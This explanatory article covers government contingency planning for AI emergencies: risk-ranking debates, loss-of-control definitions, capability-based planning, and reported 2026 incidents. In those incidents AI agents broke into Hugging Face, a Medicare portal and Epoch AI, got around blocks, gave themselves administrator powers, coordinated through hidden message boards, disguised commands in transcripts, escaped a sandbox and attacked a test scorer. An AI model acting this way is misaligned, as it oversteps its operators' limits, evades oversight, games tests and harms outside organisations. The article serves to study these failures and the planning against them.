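# Government emergency preparedness and contingency planning for AI incidents

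## Why plan for AI emergencies that nobody can put a probability on?

Government preparedness for AI incidents means deciding in advance what public authorities will do when an artificial intelligence system causes serious harm or threatens to. An AI incident occurs when the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or a serious breach of security. The company that runs the system can deal with many incidents itself, so preparedness concerns those it could not handle alone, because the harm has spread beyond its own machines or because someone outside the company has to make a decision. Since 2023 researchers, legislators and officials have argued that governments should prepare for such emergencies as they do for pandemics and large cyberattacks. One difficulty is that planners commonly start from how likely an emergency is, and there is no agreed figure for an AI emergency.

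### Contingency plans and the phases of an emergency

A contingency plan is a document, agreed in advance, that sets out who will do what in an event that may never happen. Emergency managers usually divide their work into four phases. Prevention aims to make the event less likely or less damaging. Preparedness covers plans, training, stockpiles and rehearsals. Response begins when the event does, and recovery is the slower work of repair afterwards.

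Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in August 2005. Nine days after landfall, Lee Clarke, a sociologist of disaster at Rutgers University, described the case in *Worst Case Katrina* (2005), an essay for the Social Science Research Council (SSRC). Prevention meant levees, which engineers had built on the assumption that a storm above Category 3 was very improbable. Preparedness included an exercise in July 2004 in which federal and state officials worked through an invented storm, "Hurricane Pam", with winds of 120 miles an hour, water over the levees and more than a million evacuees. They wrote action plans for rescue, medical care and shelter. In the response, Louisiana activated its emergency plan three days before landfall and the city ordered an evacuation, but nobody provided buses or free trains for people without cars, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) failed to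 request food drops that the military was ready to make. Recovery had hardly begun when Clarke wrote. Recovery can also improve prevention. In an interview about his work, Clarke recalls that after a fire destroyed much of Seattle in 1889, the city adopted modern building codes and replaced its volunteer firemen with professionals.

New Orleans had a plan and had rehearsed for a storm much like the real one, but the response still failed. Clarke had earlier coined the term "fantasy documents" for plans that reassure people without preparing anyone to act.

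### Two families of AI emergency

In an AI emergency, either an AI system acts outside its operators' control or people use AI to carry out an attack. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies the US federal government's ability to detect and respond to such threats. It works through one loss-of-control scenario and two attack scenarios.

In the first scenario, loss of control, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research, by its own estimate tenfold. Tests indicate that the system is close to being able to deceive its overseers reliably and can find weaknesses in the software that contains it. The company's leaders are unsure of their safeguards, but they put the system to work anyway because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in government to call. In the second scenario,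 a foreign actor steals a powerful model's weights (its trained numerical parameters) and uses the model for cyberattacks. In the third, users bypass the safeguards of a publicly released model and start developing biological weapons.

The two families call for different responses. An attack has a culprit whom police or intelligence services can pursue, and the AI system may be doing exactly what its user told it to do. When a system has escaped its operators' control, responders have to stop the system itself. The families can also overlap, since people might deliberately release an AI system built to act on its own. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes this route in its account of the risk of losing control.

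"Loss of control" needs a firm definition because people use the phrase for anything from a misbehaving chatbot to the end of human rule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it only for cases in which one or more general-purpose AI systems are no longer under anyone's control and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The definition has some institutional backing. The computer scientist Bengio chaired the report, leading more than 100 experts under a mandate from the nations at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley. Twenty-nine nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of its advisory panel.

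If an AI system breaks out of its test environment and its operators shut it down the same afternoon, this definition counts that as an incident, possibly a serious one, but not as a loss of control. The Singapore document uses a broader definition, which includes scenarios in which people passively cede control, even if no AI system resists them. A summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* proposes three degrees (deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control), after a survey found that existing definitions vary widely. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the narrow definition helps emergency planning by singling out the catastrophic cases, which merit a different urgency from the rest. Planners still have to ask whether a situation would be extremely costly to reverse or impossible to reverse, because the two call for different plans.

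### Ranking risks by likelihood and impact

The conventional way to decide what to prepare for is to multiply each event's estimated probability by the damage it would be expected to do, then rank the results. If a flood has a one in 100 chance of happening in any year and would cost a billion dollars, its expected cost is ten million dollars a year. A government that can do this calculation for floods, fires and power cuts can rank them and divide its budget accordingly. The method works well for hazards with a long record, and it usefully forces people to say what they will not spend money on.

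The same calculation gives widely different results for loss of control. If the damage came to, say, a trillion dollars, an official who puts the yearly chance at one in 10,000 would get an expected cost of 100 million dollars, while a colleague who puts it at one in 100 would get ten billion. Both are guessing, so the event's place in the ranking depends entirely on whose guess the planner uses. Individual researchers do offer figures. Wasil and colleagues cite Paul Christiano, then newly appointed head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, as putting the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 50 per cent. But expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly", according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and there is no series of past cases to check estimates against. In the report, published in February 2026, Bengio and his co-authors judged that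 AI systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, though not at levels that would enable loss of control. They still concluded that managing loss of control could require "substantial advance preparation".

### Clarke's case for possibilistic thinking

Clarke had argued for years against the view that an estimate of likelihood must come first. In *Worst Cases* (2005), he describes the usual opinion, that worrying about low-probability events is irrational, as "probabilistic thinking", which modern people equate with reason itself. He contrasts it with "possibilistic thinking", which focuses on consequences, such as what happens if the power grid goes down for six months or how many people might die if a chemical plant explodes. His SSRC essay illustrates the contrast with a nuclear power station. A probabilist observes that a meltdown is highly unlikely, while a possibilist wonders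 what happens if the plant has "a particularly bad day".

Clarke defends this habit partly by pointing out that people already have it. People who buy life insurance do not expect to die that day, and he notes that we call those who go without it irresponsible. Air passengers know that crashes are very rare but also how deadly one at thirty thousand feet would be, and he thinks it reasonable to worry about both the odds and the consequences. He is fond of the political scientist Scott Sagan's remark that "things that have never happened before happen all the time," and in a later article, *Possibilistic thinking*, he argues that disasters, especially the largest, do not supply a meaningful distribution of events from which to calculate probabilities.

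Asking about consequences mostly turns up facts that a planner can establish without a probability. Even without a forecast of Katrina, officials could have found out roughly how many people in New Orleans had no car. They only needed to consider that everybody might one day have to leave. The equivalent facts for AI are just as mundane, such as who at the company answers the telephone at night, which data centres run the system, and which official may lawfully give an order.

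Clarke wants possibilistic thinking to "balance" probabilistic thinking, not replace it. According to the publisher's summary of *Worst Cases*, he accepts that "we do need probabilistic thinking" as long as it does not make us forget the possibilities. When a hurricane is at sea, for example, an evacuation needs forecasters' estimates of where it will go. Another reason to keep probabilities, which his critics press harder than he does, is that the possibilities are endless. *What, Me Worry?*, a review of the book in Christianity Today, complained that his "worst cases" ranged from the loss of a single airship to the extinction of the human race, and that so elastic a notion "has little purchase". Clarke spends part of a chapter on telling a good "what if" from a bad one, which seems hard to do without some rough sense of what is likely.

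Hurricane Katrina is weaker evidence for Clarke's view than he takes it to be. The general in charge of the Army Corps of Engineers said afterwards that his engineers had been 99.5 per cent assured that the city would be safe. A 0.5 per cent chance of 150 billion dollars in damage, the early estimate Clarke quotes, is an expected loss of 750 million dollars, not counting deaths. A careful probabilist might well have asked for higher levees on that basis. Clarke himself calls the storm predictable and predicted. People failed to take a small probability seriously, and possibilistic thinking may be a good cure for that. AI is a harder case because there is no agreed probability.

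### Furedi's objection

The sociologist Frank Furedi, in *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), attacked this way of thinking and named Clarke as one of its advocates. He argues that when people ask what can possibly go wrong, the answer is always "everything", and they start to treat what is possible as likely. Because the danger is assumed to be incalculable, nobody can show that it is small, and a lack of evidence no longer counts against it. Officials who believe they face an incalculable catastrophe also believe they cannot wait, so they act first and look for evidence later.

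Furedi's main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. President Bush had said that America could not wait for "the final proof", and Donald Rumsfeld, his defence secretary, said when asked about the evidence that its absence proved nothing. Furedi draws on the terrorism scholar Jessica Stern, who saw an "action bias" in such reasoning and argued that applying precaution to Iraq had made the world more dangerous. His other example is the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, which the American and British governments described in the most dramatic terms. This example is less clear-cut than he allows, because the programmers who spent the late 1990s repairing date code could say that their work had prevented the failures. In *Worst-Case Thinking*, the security writer Schneier (2010) similarly complained that imagining the worst and then acting "as if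 it were a certainty" is only half of a cost-benefit calculation.

Applied to AI, the worry is that a government that acts on every imaginable catastrophe could ban useful research, place inspectors in every laboratory and claim emergency powers based only on a hypothetical scenario.

The usual reply is that preparing for a threat differs from pre-empting it. The Iraq war was pre-emptive, and it was ruinous because the threat it was meant to remove did not exist. Wasil and colleagues recommend a telephone line staffed by people who would recognise an AI emergency, which would cost little even if nobody ever rang it. Much preparation is also useful whichever emergency arrives. One of FEMA's regional directors said the plans that came out of the Hurricane Pam exercise would "help in other emergencies". Similarly, a government that has settled who takes charge when an AI agent (a system that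 carries out long tasks with little supervision) breaks into a hospital network is better prepared for a human gang doing the same. Planners can find such all-purpose measures through capability-based planning, in which they test each ability against many scenarios.

This reply seems right, but it defends preparation only where preparation costs little and does little harm if the alarm is false. A drill meets both conditions. Legal power to switch off an AI system that businesses and hospitals depend on may not, because a government could use it in error or abuse it, so Furedi's demand for evidence still applies there. Planners also still have to judge likelihood. Wasil and colleagues say that they deal in plausibility rather than certainty, yet they list five assumptions behind their scenarios, such as that AI could speed up AI research. They defend these assumptions by pointing to the many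 leading researchers who find them plausible, and concede that some of the threats would be considerably less likely if all five were false. They are therefore using likelihood as a coarse filter to decide which scenarios deserve a plan.

### What planners ask of governments

When advocates apply possibilistic planning to AI, they ask a government for four things:

- a response plan, agreed beforehand, that lays down who does what, in what order and on what authority;
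- legal power to halt a system, through a binding order to slow, suspend or switch it off;
- exercises, in which officials work through an invented emergency and record what went wrong;
- a lead authority, which is the body designated in advance to direct the response.

Clarke would probably disagree with the last of these. "Command and control of disaster doesn't work," he told his interviewer, and he would rather give resources to the neighbours, colleagues and fellow passengers who are there first. In an AI incident, those people are likely to be engineers at a data centre or a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models). A lead authority that tried to do their work would repeat the mistake he describes. But engineers can't settle a dispute between two ministries or decide what to tell a foreign government.

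Calls for such measures grew out of warnings. In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a US Senate committee that AI systems could enable large-scale biological attacks by 2025 or 2026. That year President Biden also ordered federal agencies to develop tests of AI capabilities and examine the threats AI could pose to critical infrastructure. In 2024 Wasil and colleagues made ten recommendations, including plans for specific scenarios, regular drills, a dedicated emergency unit and clearer division of responsibilities. They did not include a power to halt AI systems, and they noted that the government's own National Preparedness Report left out AI risk altogether. By February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) had published a framework for reducing the risk of loss of control, and IST's *Q&A* (2026) about it warned that control would probably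 not be lost all at once. Work on managing an actual loss of control followed in May, and within months planners could study incidents involving real AI agents as well as invented scenarios.

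## How quickly were the AI incidents of 2026 detected, contained and reported?

Between April and October 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into the computers of outside organisations, or tried to, while companies were training or testing the agents. Since October, US agencies have used the term "control incident" for significant actions that an agent takes without instruction and that breach the limits set by its operator. Planners can use such cases to check how quickly people respond when a real system misbehaves. In the two cases with the fullest records, OpenAI took nine days to realise that its agents had broken into one organisation and up to 55 days to discover the other break-in.

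### Hugging Face, July

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the models as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off so that the results would reflect their full ability. The agents could still reach an internal store of software packages, where they began leaving notes for one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in this way. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Two of the three investigators work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. The three concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt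 to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked.

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. According to its technical report, published on 26 August, an internal team noticed in late May that an agent was using the message board and that forbidden internet access had occurred. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that stopping it was unnecessary. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the package store out of service, and responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator powers. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaw and let the tests resume on 7 July. These repairs did not change the agents' behaviour, and by the next day agents had reached the internet by another route and set up a new message board.

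The agents entered Hugging Face's systems on Saturday 11 July. In under 13 hours they went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. Hugging Face's own staff detected them with the help of an AI-assisted monitoring system. The company published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on Thursday 16 July. By then it had closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It did not know whose agents they were, and guessed that the attacker had either bypassed the safeguards of a commercial model or used an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents came from a leading developer's own test.

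Hugging Face also had a problem that any government response team could face. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyse the attack records, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to an open-weight model on their own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the resulting reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions and ends on the afternoon of 13 July.

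OpenAI learned of its own part in the breach almost by accident. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert at 12:03 UTC led OpenAI's responders to agents that were attacking the company's own infrastructure. The responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, and in the hours between, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including access keys. The next day responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail.

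In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This was true of the attack on OpenAI's own systems, but Hugging Face had found the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI saw no connection between the two when the alert came on 19 July. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* reports that California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI itself did not catch the attack and that Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the aftermath.

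Full containment took OpenAI ten days from the alert. Its responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and shut down 311 repositories that served as message boards. By 23 July they had reported that all work with the family of experimental models was shut down. They stopped training and use of the main model on 25 July, and on 29 July they shut down another version that they had missed. Key material that earlier agents had left in the package store was also a danger. The agents behind part of the 19 July attack ran on a different model, and they used this material to regain administrator access.

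The attack on Hugging Face had by then been over for days, partly because many agents stopped when their runs ended early on 12 July. This had nothing to do with anyone's response, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many runs ended at once.

Most of this chronology comes from OpenAI's own account. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and saw more than a thousand transcripts, but their review did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change. They found that agents had disguised some of the commands they ran in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated. The disguises were small in scale, but investigators would be unwise to rely on an agent's transcript alone. Other records exist for the intrusion itself, because Hugging Face kept its own logs. METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents.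 These could take weeks or months, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains, although a narrower first inquiry could establish the basic facts sooner.

### The Medicare portal, June

Another intrusion by an OpenAI agent happened three weeks before the one at Hugging Face but took far longer to come to light. On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an agent that OpenAI had set to research medical spending requested data from a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal blocked the request, but the agent got around the block and opened both public and non-public files. OpenAI said the files contained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

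Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the later sequence, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. OpenAI therefore took up to 55 days to discover the breach and at least 29 more to report it. A rule requiring developers to report breaches as soon as they discover them would have removed only the second delay. Shortening the first would have required better monitoring of the agent in June.

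The message went to the agency's address for security tips from the public, and nobody read it for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September, informed the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline that evening. On 17 September the directorate helped to arrange a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco for 22 September, and Services Australia held several discussions with the company before then. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September. A ministerial adviser had asked that afternoon whether the agency had involved the institute, adding that "we will get asked when they were advised".

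Services Australia had rated the incident as low in impact, and a briefing of 18 September said it had no regulatory implications. The rating was probably fair given the harm done, but it also kept the incident in the ordinary process for handling software flaws, where it mattered little that an AI agent had broken in unprompted. The agency's chief information security officer planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

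Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, Australian time (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government, and he set up a taskforce to review how the government handles such cases (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, said that notices must be timely, complete and sent to the right place, and that OpenAI's had failed on these counts (The Insider, *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, citing the Australian broadcaster ABC).

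Ministers' first description of the breach was too reassuring about the agent's contacts with three other government sites. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said those contacts appeared "entirely normal". But one of the sites belonged to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, and according to Information Age's later timeline, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the institute before it turned to Medicare.

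### Incidents in other organisations' tests

Anthropic announced incidents of its own on 30 July. The Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that three of the company's models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, so at least 91 days passed between the earliest test and the announcement. One model's malicious software package ran on 15 systems. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case.

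Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, an article on the trade site Auton AI News, counts five cases in disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A thinly sourced Ukrainian article, bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, reports another, a May test in which Google's Gemini reached the systems of three companies. Some incidents occurred in tests run by a contractor, Irregular, and the public learned of these one laboratory at a time. Such separate disclosures make it hard to notice that incidents at several companies might share a cause.

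According to Cross, agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs conducted by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute ended the runs on 28 July and isolated the machines within an hour. Unlike Services Australia, it could stop the agents without asking a company, because the people running them worked for the government.

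On 20 October about 40 agents run by Trajectory Labs, a research company, began probing the live website of Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI progress and maintains a mathematics benchmark. Trajectory Labs had told the agents to obtain official answers to problems that did not exist and never to give up, but had not told them to attack anything. Epoch noticed the activity and opened a channel for the agents to write to its staff. It received 487 messages in three hours, along with more than 36,000 requests to a decoy it had prepared. Trajectory Labs tried to contain the experiment by moving it to a local copy of the site, but some agents recognised the copy and returned to the real server. These details come from andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of a report that the security news site BleepingComputer published on 16 November.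 Trajectory Labs said the agents ran on Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this independently.

### Pauses as containment

Developers also contained incidents by suspending work. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside cyber tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The companies chose when these pauses began and what they covered.

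Under new OpenAI rules, staff who receive an urgent alert about an agent are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI also claimed that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the breach closely.

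On 20 September, an agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's complaint, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, detection had improved from days to minutes, but deciding to stop the run still took about four times as long as the new rule allowed. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

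### The delays compared

Each interval in the table runs from the start of the incident unless otherwise noted. For Hugging Face, it runs from 11 July, when agents entered its systems.

| Incident | Detection | Containment | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, 11–13 July | Hugging Face: within 5 days. OpenAI: alert after 8 days, link found after 9 | Hugging Face: within 5 days. OpenAI: from day 8 to day 18 | 9 days | Within 5 days, by Hugging Face to law enforcement | Hugging Face: 5 days. OpenAI: 10 days |
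| OpenAI agent on the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI: within 55 days | Portal offline after 89 days | 84 days | Agency: 84 days. Prime minister's office: 93 days | 98 days |
| Anthropic models in three organisations, from April | No date given | No date given | No date given | No date given | At least 91 days for the earliest |
| UK AISI test runs, ended 28 July | No date given | Machines isolated within an hour | No date given | The operator was a government body | No date given |
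| OpenAI training run, 20 September | OpenAI: within minutes (alleged) | About 2 hours after detection (alleged) | No date given | No date given | Within 5 days |
| Trajectory Labs agents at Epoch AI, 20 October | Epoch AI, the target | No date given | Epoch found out for itself | No date given | Within 27 days |

Hugging Face and Epoch AI both detected the agents themselves, but they are technology organisations with staff who watch for this kind of activity. Services Australia had a 24-hour security centre and noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it. A plan that relies on victims to raise the alarm would work best for organisations like the first two, which need it least.

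No public authority directed the response to the Hugging Face intrusion. Hugging Face cleaned its own systems, and OpenAI worked with lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike and the companies its agents had affected. In Australia, officials directed the work on the portal, but only OpenAI could tell them what the agent had done and whether it had stopped. They didn't have this information until the company chose to write to them.

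The cases in the table are also a small and possibly unrepresentative share of all incidents. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 loss-of-control incidents but had reported only 27 publicly, though the 80 were not necessarily all successful attacks. According to Inc. Russia, California's complaint also alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations, mostly without a public announcement. OpenAI replies that it has published a detailed technical report and that every large developer faces similar risks. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Many of those may turn out to be trivial, but nobody can calculate a typical delay from the few that have become public, and any such figure would leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed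 yet.

People disagree about how serious these incidents were. Marles called the impact of the Medicare breach relatively minor, while an investigator of the Hugging Face attack, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". They can both be right, because Marles was describing the damage and the investigator was considering what might come next. Responders contained every incident in the table, and none was a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could end their runs once it knew what they were doing. That would not have stopped a copy of the model running on someone else's computers.

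## Which emergencies should a plan cover?

Governments have no agreed estimate of how likely an AI model is to end up running beyond its developer's reach, which makes it hard to rank that emergency against floods or power cuts. They also can't write a detailed plan for every imagined AI emergency, so they need a way to choose which ones to cover.

### How the British register selects risks

The UK government ranks possible emergencies in a confidential National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and publishes a version of it as the National Risk Register. For each risk, officials score the likelihood and impact of a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version after discarding highly unlikely variations. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that this procedure shuts out the kind of risk that advanced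 AI poses, because it excludes emerging risks that are more than two years away or have a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year.

Official documents support this only in part. Undated NSRA guidance, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as evidence, requires a credible possibility that the risk will occur within two years. In general this means evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance in the next year. (At one point the guidance gives the figure as 0.00001 per cent, which should be 0.001 per cent.) An attack can also qualify without a probability estimate if there is credible evidence that somebody has the intent and capability to carry it out and that the country is vulnerable.

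The two-year horizon has since changed. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, the 2022 assessment looked ahead five years for accidents and natural hazards and two for malicious acts. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the same periods. The guide's account of the method does not repeat the minimum likelihood of 1 in 100,000, and its lowest likelihood band covers everything under 0.2 per cent.

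For loss of control, the floor is probably a smaller obstacle than the demand for evidence. An official who guesses that the chance is one in 10,000 a year is already at ten times the floor, but the older guidance lets officials set a risk aside when "there is not enough evidence to be able to assess it". Intelligence services can look for evidence that a group intends to attack with AI. Loss of control may involve no attacker, in which case officials can assess it only by estimating its probability. A member of the House of Lords committee on extreme risks complained more generally that the system had "a bias against low-likelihood, high-impact risks", in a debate transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023).

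The government also puts AI in the wrong category for emergency planning. The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events such as a flood or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks, which cause harm over years, are assessed in a separate document and handled mostly through policy changes. The 2026 guide still gives AI as an example of a chronic risk, although officials must consider how it could worsen acute ones. But a model that copied itself to other machines over a weekend would be an acute emergency.

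In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, replied in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the science and technology department already included them in a separate AI risk register. He did not commit to adding them to the national one. The next edition, published in July, added seven risks, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure and on water infrastructure, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register*.

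### The wrong pandemic

Mengesha and colleagues' main evidence against ranking by likelihood is COVID-19. They write that pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but that the preparations did not allow for people who spread the virus without symptoms. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Report and Recommendations In Brief* supports the broad point, recording that the country had planned for an influenza outbreak but was not adequately prepared for the pandemic that came. The first criticism of risk assessment in a summary of the inquiry by NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service trusts, was too much reliance on a single scenario, pandemic influenza.

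This case counts less against ranking than it seems to, because officials put a pandemic at the top of their list and a pandemic arrived. Their mistake was to treat one disease as representative of all the others. According to NHS Providers' summary, planners had also concentrated on coping with the impact of the disease instead of preventing its spread. That would have been a failing in a severe influenza pandemic too.

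The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends planning for a wider range of scenarios instead of single worst cases. The 2026 register now includes "disease X", a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent. An AI planner would repeat the influenza mistake by preparing in detail for one scenario, such as terrorists using a stolen model to make a biological weapon, and assuming that the same plan would work for another, such as an AI agent that had escaped.

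### Capability-based planning

Mengesha and colleagues, writing as members of Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, propose starting from what a government must be able to do. Planners would collect a wide range of scenarios, test each ability against all of them, and prioritize the abilities that are useful most often or matter most in the worst cases.

Defence planners have worked this way for decades, and US homeland security adopted the approach in the 2000s. The abilities in the Target Capabilities List of 2007, associated with the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), came from 15 National Planning Scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues treat the list as a warning because 12 of the 15 scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list towards that threat, and because the scenarios kept shaping the list long after the threats had changed.

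To avoid a similar bias, they sort AI emergencies into four classes and ask three yes-or-no questions about each class.

| Threat class | Questions that separate the scenarios |
|---|---|
| Loss of control | Is deployment of the AI, or access to it, concentrated? Is the harm tangible? Have AI systems already begun to improve themselves? |
| Concentration of power | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised to use the AI for this purpose? Does the AI act without human approval? |
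| AI and biology | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is the actor authorised? Is access concentrated? |
| AI and cyber | Does somebody intend the outcome? Is access concentrated? Does the AI act without human approval? |

Three questions with two answers each give eight combinations per class, or 32 in all. The paper lists the number of scenarios as 28 in one place and 29 in another, so the team apparently left some combinations empty. When several scenarios fitted one combination, the team preferred the more severe ones. The grid makes planners consider cases they might otherwise skip, such as an authorised researcher who accidentally causes a biological disaster. Wasil and colleagues, by contrast, picked their three scenarios by hand.

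A capability, in this method, is a function applied to a target. "Contain × compute", for example, means that a government can cut off the machines on which an AI system runs. The team listed 65 such pairs. Raters then take one capability and one scenario at a time and answer three yes-or-no questions, which the paper calls gates:

- Applicable (A): does the scenario create a need for this capability?
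- Deployable (D): could a generally competent government improvise it in time, without specific preparation?
- Necessary (N): would the response fail without it, because nothing else could realistically take its place?

If the capability is not applicable, the raters leave the rest blank. Otherwise, they also score its effectiveness and externalities from 1 to 3. Effectiveness (E) runs from negligible (1) to major (3), which means the capability changes the course of the crisis. Externalities (X) measure the harm done by the response itself, from money and effort alone (1) to severe harm that lasts for years or falls on people who were hardly at risk (3). The scenario itself gets a severity score (S) of 1 for a national emergency, 2 for a global catastrophe or 3 for a threat to human existence.

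A government can then apply whatever rule suits its attitude to risk. Two of the rules, for a capability *c* and scenarios *s*, are:

No-regret(*c*) = |{*s* : A = 1 and E ≥ 2 and X ≤ 2}|

Insurance(*c*) = |{*s* : N = 1 and E ≥ 2 and S ≥ 2}|

The vertical bars mean "the number of". The no-regret rule counts the scenarios in which a capability helps at least partly without severe side effects. The insurance rule counts the global or existential catastrophes in which it helps and has no substitute. The name "no-regret" is too favorable, because the rule allows a score of X = 2, which already means significant harm to others. The insurance rule ignores externalities. Neither rule uses D, which measures how much of the work planners must do before the emergency.

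### A worked example

One of the paper's examples is an unreleased model that copies itself to rented cloud machines. The timetable and ratings below are invented to illustrate the method and don't come from the paper.

Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's systems on Friday evening. The developer notices at noon on Saturday and tells the government which cloud provider is hosting the copy. By Monday morning, the copy has set up a second copy with a provider abroad. The first capability to rate is "contain × compute". The second is "mobilise × institutions", the ability to bring the relevant agencies together under one lead.

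A rater first looks for the earliest moment the government could use each capability. That moment comes when the need has arisen, a well-meaning government knows it should act, and the action can reach its target. On Friday evening nobody in government knows. At noon on Saturday all three conditions hold, so the rater scores both capabilities as if the government used them then.

Containment scores 3 for effectiveness, because cutting off the only copy ends the escape. It is necessary, because the developer can't switch off machines that belong to somebody else. It scores 2 for externalities, because other customers share some of the machines. For the deployable gate, the rater considers the situation at the last moment before delay makes matters worse, which here is Sunday night. If no law allows an official to order a cloud provider to disconnect a customer, the government will not pass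 one by then, and containment fails the gate.

Mobilising institutions is easier to improvise, because a competent government can get the right people on a call within a day. Mobilisation helps but does not stop an incident by itself, and a single agency with the right powers could manage one without mobilising others.

| Criterion (illustrative ratings) | Contain × compute | Mobilise × institutions |
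|---|---|---|
| Applicable | Yes | Yes |
| Deployable without preparation | No | Yes |
| Necessary | Yes | No |
| Effectiveness | 3 | 2 |
| Externalities | 2 | 1 |
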